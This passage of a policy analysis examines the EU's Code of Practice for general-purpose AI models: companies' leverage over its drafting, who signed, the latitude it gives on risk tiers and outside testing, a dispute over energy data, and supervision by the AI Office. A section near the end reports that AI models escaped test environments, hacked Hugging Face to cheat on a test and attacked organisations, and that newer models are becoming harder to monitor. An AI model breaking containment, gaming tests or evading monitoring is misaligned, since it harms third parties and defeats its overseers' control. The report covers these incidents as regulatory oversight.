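Companies could influence the Code without lobbying, because they were free not to sign it. If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all refused, the AI Office would have had to examine each company's own methods from scratch. The chairs therefore had a reason to keep the Code acceptable to the main companies.

### Warnings in early 2025

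Some companies openly threatened not to sign. On 4 February 2025, while the second draft was under discussion, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, spoke against signing at a company event in Brussels. He called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory understood Meta's position to be that it would not sign without significant changes.

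Google was less explicit. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told Politico that the Code was a "step in the wrong direction" for European competitiveness. Haeck (2025), who reported the remark on 10 February, wrote that the plan was "in peril" after the criticism from the two companies. Because companies can refuse to sign the Code, their criticism threatens it more than it would an ordinary regulation.

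That spring, a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, so the drafters did not want to give them everything, "but enough to get them to sign". The source was anonymous and was guessing at the drafters' motives. The copyright co-chair's judgment that the final text already reflected the key actors' red lines is stronger evidence, because the co-chair wrote part of the text. But those actors included the Commission as well as the companies, and the co-chair's argument was based on the speed of the process, not on anything a company told the chairs.

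### A worked example

How much a company can gain by threatening not to sign the Code depends on what would happen to it if it refused. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A hypothetical provider expects to pay €40 million a year to prove compliance without the Code. If the Code failed, the Commission might write binding common rules, which would cost the provider €100 million a year. The provider thinks there is a 10% chance that its refusal to sign would lead to such rules. Refusing would therefore cost it, on average, 0.9 × €40 million + 0.1 × €100 million = €46 million a year. It will sign the Code if doing so costs less than that, and otherwise refuse.

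More generally, suppose *A* is the cost of alternative means, *R* is the cost of common rules, and *p* is the chance that refusing to sign leads to common rules. The company will then sign a Code that costs up to (1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × *R*. Cost is only a rough guide to strictness, because a cheap measure can protect people better than expensive paperwork. But if the drafters have already found the cheapest way to achieve each aim, they can ask for more when the company will accept a higher cost.

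| What the company expects if it refuses | Calculation, in € million | Most expensive Code it would sign |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of common rules | 40 | €40 million |
| 10% chance of common rules | 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 | €46 million |
| 30% chance of common rules | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 | €58 million |
| 10% chance, and alternative means cost €50 million | 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 | €55 million |

The Commission can raise the limit by making common rules more likely, or by making it more burdensome to stay outside the Code, as in the last row. It has done the second by warning that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information and, when it published the Code, by promising signatories a "reduced administrative burden".

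Until July 2026 the Commission had another way to put pressure on companies that stayed out. It could give the Code general validity, which might have forced companies that had refused the Code to follow it anyway. Suppose the company put the chance of this at 20%, and expected to pay €10 million on top of the Code's cost for adopting it late. It now has a 70% chance of paying €40 million, a 20% chance of paying for the Code plus €10 million, and a 10% chance of paying €100 million. If the Code costs *C*, the company is indifferent between signing and refusing when

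*C* = 0.7 × 40 + 0.2 × (*C* + 10) + 0.1 × 100,

which gives *C* = €50 million. Without general validity, the limit falls back to €46 million. The power raises the limit because a company that may have to follow the Code anyway saves less by refusing it.

The AI Omnibus removed this power a year after the chairs had finished, so the change cannot have affected the 2025 text, but it matters for the next version. The Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but one company's departure would not make the existing Code inadequate. Companies will therefore probably have more bargaining power when the AI Office revises the Code than they had in 2025, unless the Commission makes alternative means of compliance more burdensome.

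#### More than one company

Companies differ in how costly a Code they would sign. If three companies would accept Codes costing up to €46 million, €58 million and €70 million, drafters who want all three signatures must keep the cost to €46 million or less. If they are willing to lose the first company, they can go up to €58 million. The most reluctant company therefore has the most influence, but only as long as the drafters think they need its signature.

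The risk of refusing to sign also depends on what other companies do. If every large provider refused, the Code would fail and the Commission would be much more likely to write common rules. It would have little reason to do so if only one refused, so a company takes less risk by staying out when it expects its rivals to sign than when it expects them to refuse.

The Commission's own fallback was weak. Common rules would have needed a vote by the member states, and the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2025. Until those rules were in place, the AI Office would have had to judge a different set of methods for each provider. A company could therefore have had bargaining power even if refusing would have been worse for it than signing, as long as the AI Office believed it might refuse.

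### Pressure from outside the drafting

In 2025 the US government, the Commission's own change of priorities and European companies all made a strict alternative to the Code less credible.

JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the AI summit in Paris in February that the world needed regulation that fosters AI "rather than strangles it", as quoted in Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). That month the Trump administration issued an executive order threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes or fines on US technology companies. At the end of April, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the Act. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Kroet that the Commission had received the letter.

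The threat of tariffs mattered more for what would happen if companies refused to sign than for any particular measure in the Code. If fining a US company could start a trade dispute, the company had less reason to fear a fine, and the Commission had less reason to impose common rules on it. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the large technology companies "weaponised" the US government. The companies stood to benefit, but the administration opposed European digital rules for its own reasons, and the published evidence does not show that a company asked for the letter.

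The Commission had also begun to put competitiveness first. At the Paris summit, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe should be "one of the leading AI continents", and Virkkunen promised to implement the Act in an innovation-friendly way. The Commission had already dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have let consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Companies could therefore reasonably doubt that the Commission would respond to a failed Code with stricter rules.

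In early July, dozens of large European companies also asked the Commission, in an open letter, to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. Kaplan put the number at 44 and named Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, according to TipRanks. TechFinitive's *Google signs EU AI code despite concerns* gives the number as 45, including Spotify, and reports that Google and Meta also wanted a two-year delay.

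A pause would have weakened the Code more than any change to its wording. Until the duties applied, a provider would have had no compliance to prove, so the €40 million in the example would have been close to zero and hardly any Code would have been worth signing. But the Commission declined to pause the duties, as The Decoder reported, and those for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Its refusal is the best evidence that it did not concede everything. It is weaker evidence about the drafting, because the chairs had almost finished when the letter appeared.

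### Who signed

The day after the Commission published the Code, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still studying it. Their trade association, the CCIA, complained that "signatories remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories", according to Stieffatre in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, welcomed the protection of trade secrets and the "additional flexibility", but wanted companies to have more time to comply.

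OpenAI soon announced that it would sign. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company probably would too, and he welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry", according to an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website.

Meta refused to sign on 18 July. Kaplan wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also cited the European companies' letter in support, but the letter asked for a delay to the Act and did not call on anyone to reject the Code. Mistral, which had also asked for a delay, signed the Code.

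Some of the Code's measures may indeed go further than the Act, but the complaint about legal uncertainty is less convincing, because a company that doesn't sign has even less certainty. Meta may have judged that its own methods would be cheaper. In 2026 it accepted the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*), so it did not reject codes on principle.

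Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. Walker now said that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals", but he still expressed concern about competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) quotes his statement that Google would be joining "several other companies, including US model providers". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted only the Safety and Security chapter.

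Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission's first list, published on 1 August, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, with xAI still mentioned separately. The Commission does not explain the drop, but all seven companies named above remained on the list. Meta was still missing, as were Apple, which had been invited to the provider workshops, and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

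#### What the signatures reveal

Google may have changed its position because the chairs revised the text enough to make the Code acceptable to it, or it may have been willing to sign something stricter all along and criticised the drafts to get better terms. Its public statements would look much the same in either case. The CCIA's complaint is hard to interpret for the same reason. The group represents Amazon and Google, and both signed within three weeks of its warning that signatories would be worse off.

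Meta's refusal is more informative because it shows that the chairs did not write a Code that every large provider would sign. Either they misjudged what Meta would accept or they decided that its signature was not worth the concessions needed to get it. The co-chair's judgment about red lines therefore does not hold for Meta, or for xAI on the two of the three chapters it objected to.

xAI's partial signature also points to a weakness in the drafters' position. If a company had to take the whole Code or none of it, it might accept a copyright measure it disliked for the sake of an easier way to show that it met its safety duties. Once the Commission accepts signatures on single chapters, each chapter has to be worth signing by itself. No other company on the list has made use of this, but any signatory could cite the precedent during a revision.

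### Refusing the Code without escaping the law

The main objection to this account of bargaining power is that the Act's duties bind Meta just as they bind OpenAI. By refusing to sign, Meta gave up one way to prove that it meets those duties.

How much this weakens the threat depends on what the Commission accepts instead. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is right, the Office judges all providers against the Code, whether or not they signed. Suppose a non-signatory must adopt methods as costly as the Code's and then spend €5 million explaining them. Leaving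 common rules aside, refusing would cost it €5 million more than signing, however strict the Code was, so its threat to refuse would not be credible.

The Act itself requires only adequate means of meeting the duties, so a company could argue that a cheaper method achieves the same result. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on any non-signatory's methods, so nobody outside it knows how large a saving it would accept. The chairs knew even less in 2025, when the AI Office's enforcement powers were still a year away, and the companies could exploit that uncertainty.

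Companies that signed the Code still face scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. If signatories face close questioning while Meta satisfies the AI Office by doing much less than the Code requires, other companies will have good reason to leave, or to demand a lighter Code as a condition of staying.

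## How much the final Code leaves to the companies' own judgment

Companies can influence the standard by which the AI Office judges them, both by lobbying over the Code's wording and by deciding how to apply whatever that wording leaves open. Applying open wording requires no lobbying and continues long after the drafters have finished. A company that persuades the drafters to replace a precise measure with a general principle can later choose what the principle means in practice.

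The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) leaves the most important choices to companies. It specifies in some detail which steps signatories must take, by when, and what they must tell the AI Office. But it sets no level of risk at which a signatory must hold a model back, so each company sets its own.

### From the framework to the release

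A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. The Framework must include the company's criteria for acceptable risk, the people responsible and an estimate of when its models will reach a higher level of risk. The company must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The Office does not have to approve the Framework, and would have about a week to read it before the release if the company met both deadlines on the last day.

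The company then identifies the systemic risks of its model. Every signatory must assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation). The company also lists other possible risks and decides which of them are systemic. It must consider relevant information from the AI Office, so the Office can point out a risk, but the Code gives the Office no power to add one to the list.

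For each risk, the company works out how harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code requires the tests to be at least state of the art and the testers to be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The chairs consider 20 business days a suitable minimum for most evaluations. But the company picks the tests, and it may express its estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical" rather than in numbers. The AI Office can check the work afterwards, because it receives the results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and it can ask for more.

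The company has the most freedom in deciding how much risk to accept. For each compulsory risk, it defines "systemic risk tiers", levels of risk described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this approach ensures that the risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin in case, for example, the tests underestimated the model. The Code does not say how high the tiers should be, and the margin only has to be "appropriate".

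CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that requiring companies to set these criteria in advance prevents them from adjusting their tolerance flexibly before a release. The requirement does restrain companies, but they can get around part of it. A signatory may update its Framework, and the Code has no rule against raising a tier shortly before the next model reaches it. The company would have to explain the change in a changelog, send the new version to the AI Office and justify the new criteria.

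If the company finds the risks acceptable, it may release the model. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then repeat the assessment before going ahead. This is one of the firmest rules in the chapter, but it depends on the company's own finding about its product.

The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which must include a detailed justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company should send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days late. The Office might then not see the full test results until three weeks after the public has started using the model.

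The Code does not require anyone outside the company to approve a release. The AI Office can overrule the company only by using the Commission's powers under the Act, which include evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The chairs were more precise about cybersecurity. A signatory chooses which attackers to protect its models from, but it must at least plan for insiders and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also adopt listed protections, such as multi-factor authentication, or replace them with something that achieves the same objective. The chairs could have set a similar minimum for acceptable risk, for instance by naming abilities that no model may have without certain safeguards. They probably found this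 harder because specialists agree much more about how to protect a network than about how much help with an attack a model can acceptably give.

### What "appropriate" means

Much of the companies' discretion depends on the word "appropriate". The chapter's glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers" as the best at the time. Companies therefore help set the standard by what they do. If they all abandoned an expensive test, it might stop being best practice.

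Two provisions limit the companies' discretion. The glossary defines the state of the art as going "beyond best practice" and includes research in it, so academics and independent testers can raise the standard whether or not companies agree. Both the Framework and the evaluations must meet that standard. Signatories also accept that they must read the chapter in light of its purpose and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the Office can narrow their choices without rewriting the Code.

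The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU Publications Office released on 28 October 2026, shows how officials can start to fill in the Code's open wording. It covers Commitment 8, on who within a company manages systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. Signatories must spread these across the organisation "as suitable" for its structure.

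The chairs also described an arrangement that counts as fulfilling the measure, though this is distinct from the Act's presumption of conformity. In a large company, for example, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. But the arrangement applies only "as appropriate" for the risks of the company's models, so it leaves open what is appropriate, which it was supposed to settle.

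According to the report, Measure 8.1 is the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying. The report interprets the measure using its ordinary wording, context and purpose, along with principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then compares the measure with best practice in other safety-critical industries, which makes the benchmark less dependent on what AI companies happen to do, and turns the results into a detailed checklist. The checklist is only a recommendation, so a signatory can depart from it, but the AI Office would have an obvious reason to ask why. A similar checklist for risk tiers would restrict companies much more.

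### Two limits for the same cyber risk

Suppose Companies D and E have both signed the chapter. Each tests its new model in 200 simulated attacks on a well-defended corporate network, and each model gets into the network in 60 of them, or 30%.

In a hypothetical example, Company D sets one tier at 20%, above which it will not release a model without extra safeguards, and a higher tier at 60%. Company E sets a single tier at 50%. Both subtract five percentage points as a safety margin. Real criteria would combine several tests.

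| | Company D | Company E |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the model | 30% | 30% |
| Tier at which extra safeguards become necessary | 20% | 50% |
| Limit after the safety margin | 15% | 45% |
| Result | Must add safeguards and reassess | May release the model |

Both companies can comply with the Code, because their tiers are measurable, describe what the model can do and include a level it has not reached. The Code does not require them to choose the same number, and there may be a good reason for the difference. For instance, Company E might offer its model only to security firms it has vetted.

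The AI Office's best ground for objecting would be that Company E has not justified its limit. If Company E argued only that most attacks fail, it would not show that the tier "ensures" an acceptable risk, as Measure 4.1 requires, because a criminal can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. At Company E's limit of 45%, it is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a defence that stops one may stop the next, so the true figures could be lower.

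The Office could also object to the safety margin. If outside researchers with better tools got the same model to succeed in half of the attacks, a margin of five percentage points would be too small.

Company D's stricter limit would be less useful to the Office. It shows that a lower limit is feasible, but a limit that only one company uses isn't "accepted amongst providers". If most signatories had chosen 50%, industry practice would support Company E, and the Office would have to rely on research or on the purpose of the chapter.

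### When a company can skip outside testers

Independent testing is the main check on these judgments before a release. Between 62% and 87% of experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, depending on the type of risk. The Code requires independent testing for each systemic risk, but the provider chooses the testers, and both exceptions to the requirement also depend on the provider's judgment.

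A provider does not need outside testers if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different way for its model to cause harm, and the model must not score higher than the reference on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no other known difference that would make the model more dangerous.

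The reference model does not have to have gone through the Code's risk assessment. Any model on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can qualify, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The chairs' statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, names OpenAI's o3 among the most advanced models of the time. OpenAI could therefore use o3 as the reference for a smaller model released later, even if no outside evaluator had tested o3 in the way the Code requires. The exception is much less useful for the newest and most capable models, because they score far above anything from mid-2025.

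A company might try to stretch the exception by comparing each model with the one before it, so that many small increases added up to a large one. The text seems to prevent this. A newer model can serve as a reference only after a full risk assessment, and another passage counts the steps skipped for an exempt model as missing from that assessment. The chairs could have ruled the practice out more clearly.

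The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified testers but fails to appoint any. The company must start looking early, and the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. To qualify, testers need expertise in the risk, adequate information security and, if they see confidential information, an agreement to protect it. A company could offer terms so unattractive that no good tester would accept them, though the AI Office could reply that the Code also obliges companies to give testers adequate access, time and resources. A company that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account, but may still release the model.

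In both cases the company's Model Report has to justify the absence of outside testers. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. A company that found no tester before release therefore still has to provide this access. Evaluators may publish their findings, and the company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

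### Risks to fundamental rights

Risks to fundamental rights are not on the compulsory list, so the company decides which of them are systemic. It must consider examples that include discrimination, threats to privacy and free expression, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images shared without consent. The company applies the Act's definition of systemic risk, including the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

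The result could vary a lot between rights. If an advanced model were much better than older models at identifying who wrote an anonymous post from its writing style, a company would find it hard to argue that this threat to privacy has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. It could make that argument much more easily about a bias that older models share, even if the bias harmed more people.

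If a company decides that a risk is not systemic, it does not have to set criteria for it or have outsiders test for it. The company must describe in its Model Report how it identified its risks, and the AI Office can ask for records of key decisions, but the Code does not expressly require the company to give a reason for every risk it leaves off the list. If a company accepts that a risk to fundamental rights is systemic, it may still use criteria other than measurable tiers where tiers are unsuitable, but it may not do so for the four compulsory risks.

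Some protection of fundamental rights remains whatever the company decides. Signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics. They must also report serious incidents in which their model led to an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. They have 15 days from learning of the model's involvement, compared with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But these reports come only after the harm that risk assessment is meant to prevent.

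### Compared with what companies already did

If the Code only described what the leading companies were already doing, they could comply with little effort or change. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with the commitments and practices that leading AI companies had adopted voluntarily.

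This kind of comparison can show which measures had precedents in the industry, but not how demanding the final Code is, partly because the chairs changed the safety section considerably after the third draft. A public commitment also doesn't prove that a company keeps it, and a measure that matches the most careful company's practice may still require much more than other companies do.

The Code and companies' existing safety policies overlap most clearly in their basic design, since both rely on a company describing in advance how it will handle dangerous capabilities. This allowed METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, to combine them in a template for a safety framework. The template is based mainly on the Code and partly on elements common to the companies' policies. It contains placeholders for companies to fill in, and METR does not present it as an ideal framework.

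The final Code goes beyond a voluntary policy mainly in its procedures. A signatory can't withhold its full Framework or Model Report from the AI Office, and it must report incidents by fixed deadlines and explain any lack of outside testers. The Code sets no common limit on acceptable risk that could be compared with existing practice. A company could keep its existing risk tiers if it could justify them, but one without tiers would have to create some.

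*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, was more optimistic. Two days after the Code was published, it predicted that the Code would probably shift leading companies towards safer practices. That may prove right, especially for companies that had done little before. But this was a forecast about incentives, and only evidence of what signatories have changed since 2025 could confirm it.

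### Energy data and the limits of an adequate Code

A dispute over energy consumption in the Transparency chapter's documentation form raises the question of whether the Code can ask for less than the Act. The Act requires providers to document how much energy their models consume. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that providers who don't know this figure can base it on the computing resources they used.

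Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act throughout the legislative process, objected that the Code let companies avoid disclosing energy data. On 29 July, Bertuzzi reported that Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to fix this in its adequacy assessment (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). Three days later, the AI Office and the Board found the Code adequate. That autumn, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman that an exemption for missing data violated the Act and made its transparency duties unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

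The fallback in the Act makes the exemption hard to defend. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, on hardware that performs 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule including cooling, training would have used 4 × 10¹³ joules, or about 11 gigawatt-hours. If the company's cloud supplier revealed only that the hardware performs between 4 × 10¹¹ and 6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, the company could still give a range of roughly 9 to 14 gigawatt-hours. Companies already have to track their training operations because of the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so a company without a meter reading should estimate its energy use rather than leave the field empty.

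The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. In early 2026 Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to address the energy rules specifically and explain why it believed it could not assess individual elements of the Code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

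The Commission had a point about amending the text, since independent chairs had written it. But judging the whole Code requires reading its parts, and the Commission could have asked for a correction before the assessment. Rejecting the entire Code over one exemption, a day before the duties began to apply, would have been drastic.

If the Commission is right about its role, a code can pass the adequacy assessment even if one of its measures requires less than the Act does. The legal duty stays the same, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a provider that left out its energy data could still breach Article 53. But in practice, a gap in the Code may protect companies for as long as the Commission chooses to check only whether they follow the Code.

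Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code by implementing act, and Anjinho asked how the Commission would decide whether to do so. The AI Omnibus removed that power in July 2026, before the inquiry ended. Anjinho closed the case on 8 October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot rewrite the Code, so closing the inquiry did not itself remove the exemption.

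In April 2026 the Commission asked AI developers to contribute to a study of energy consumption that would support the Act's energy objectives and the design of a possible energy label, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). If the study produces a common method for estimating consumption, companies will find it much harder to argue that they have no figure to report.

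## How the Commission supervises companies that signed

Signing the Code does not protect a company from formal questions. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the only two companies it has since publicly named as formally questioned, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both signatories. It is harder to tell whether signatories get gentler treatment in less visible ways, because the Commission has not named the other companies it has written to. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have opened a formal investigation into any provider, found one in breach or fined one.

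### A year without fines

From August 2025 to August 2026, the duties applied, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them. It had promised to assume good faith if signatories needed time to carry out all their commitments, and its FAQ gave the cybersecurity measures as an example. This was reasonable, since few companies could overhaul their cybersecurity in the three weeks between the Code's publication and the start of the duties. The Commission said it was being patient because the Code was new, so a signatory that still lacks important measures can no longer count on that patience with much confidence.

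Mätzler, the lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative". He saw it first hand, though from the companies' side. His remark covers providers in general, so it doesn't show that supervision was easier on signatories than on other providers.

Cooperation achieved little on the training-data summary. By late August 2026, many developers had supplied only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some had also failed to answer the Commission's informal questions about copyright. Because the Code does not cover the summary, these gaps are weak evidence of how well signatories followed the Code, but they suggest that some companies did not take the duties very seriously before the Commission could fine them.

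### The signatory taskforce

During that first year, the signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the taskforce's purpose is "to facilitate a coherent application of the Code", and publishes its rules of procedure and list of members in a document called the Vademecum. Joining is optional, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, have no seat, and neither do rightsholders or campaign groups.

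The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, two weeks before enforcement began. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how information about how models are used after release could improve risk assessments. The members also discussed what signatories must publish about their web crawlers and how rightsholders can get automatic notifications when that information changes.

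The most important topic was "marginal-risk clauses" in companies' safety frameworks, under which a company may change its safety approach if a competitor releases a capable but potentially unsafe model. The reasoning is that holding back a dangerous model achieves little when a similar one is already on sale. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead all the others to relax their limits. The AI Office stressed that companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

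The taskforce therefore gives companies a continuing say in how the Code is interpreted, but not control over it. On marginal risk, the AI Office used the meeting to narrow the companies' freedom. But members learn early how the Office interprets a measure and can argue against that interpretation before it is settled, with no rightsholder or independent evaluator present to respond. Agreement among members can also influence what counts as best practice under the Safety and Security chapter, because common practice among providers helps define it.

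The Commission also takes advice on the Code from other sources. It published the October 2026 report on who should manage risk within a company, and since June it has had a scientific panel of independent experts. There is also an Advisory Forum with commercial and non-commercial members, and one of its co-chairs comes from the digital rights group CDT Europe. Uuk reports that the AI Office briefed the forum on enforcement in November, but the topics members considered for future work were AI companions and AI agents. The forum gives campaign groups a way to question the AI Office, but they do not yet have a regular meeting about the Code's wording.

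### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Commissioner Virkkunen described the requests to Euractiv that week. She wanted to know how companies protected their models, online and physically, "to prevent humans or AI from stealing the model". The Commission also asked how much access companies gave to external evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside and how they monitored the use of a model after its release. The Code sets out commitments on all of these matters, so a signatory that had followed it should have had most of the answers ready.

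Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright law. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions.

#### Did signing make a difference?

Virkkunen did not name the recipients, confirming only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were recipients.

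The copyright requests must have gone to many companies that had not signed the Code. The Commission listed only 21 full signatories in September, so even if all of them received a request, about ten or more of the recipients had not signed the Copyright chapter. Signatories may also have received requests, and signing would not have excused a company that had failed to publish its summary.

The security requests are more revealing because the Commission did not send them to every provider. Virkkunen explained that it had already been in "very close dialogue" with some of them in recent months. A company could have had such a dialogue without signing, but taskforce members already had a forum for it. If the companies that received no request were mostly signatories, then signing did bring the lighter treatment the Commission had promised. If they included Meta, which did not sign, the dialogue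 mattered more than the signature. The Commission could settle this by publishing how many signatories and non-signatories received each set of questions, without naming any company.

According to Euractiv, if a company leaves a request unanswered, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine only if it fails to answer that one.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the escaped agents

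In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The models used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

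*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI incident from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the blog post.

The Commission demanded information from both companies in early October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It did so because the AI Office thought the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

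The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By November the Commission also wanted to know about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

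These questions are consistent with the Commission's promise to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Signatories have committed to report serious incidents and keep their risk assessments up to date, so an escaped model is an obvious reason to check whether they have done so. But signing does not spare a company from detailed questions about its safety practices.

#### Whether the Act covers the incidents

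Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a laboratory.

The companies' best argument is that the Act exempts research and does not count prototypes as general-purpose models. But the Article 55 duty to manage systemic risks also covers risks from developing a model. Which side is right may depend on whether the company had already put the model on the EU market. A model that customers could buy is hard to describe as a prototype, even if it escaped during an internal test. The companies' case is much stronger for an unreleased model.

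Signing the Code would not settle whether the Act covers internal tests. If a court held that the Act did not cover them, the Commission could not fine a signatory for breaking its promise to manage risks during development.

#### The prospect of formal investigations

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into both companies, possibly that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

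If the investigations go ahead, they will be the first real test of how much signing the Code helps a company. OpenAI and Anthropic could cite their adherence to the Code as evidence, and the Commission would have to decide publicly how much it counted. Until then, the absence of fines is weak evidence of leniency. The first requests went out three weeks after the powers took effect, and four months is a short time to collect answers, assess them and prove that a company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission also cannot enforce the rules until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

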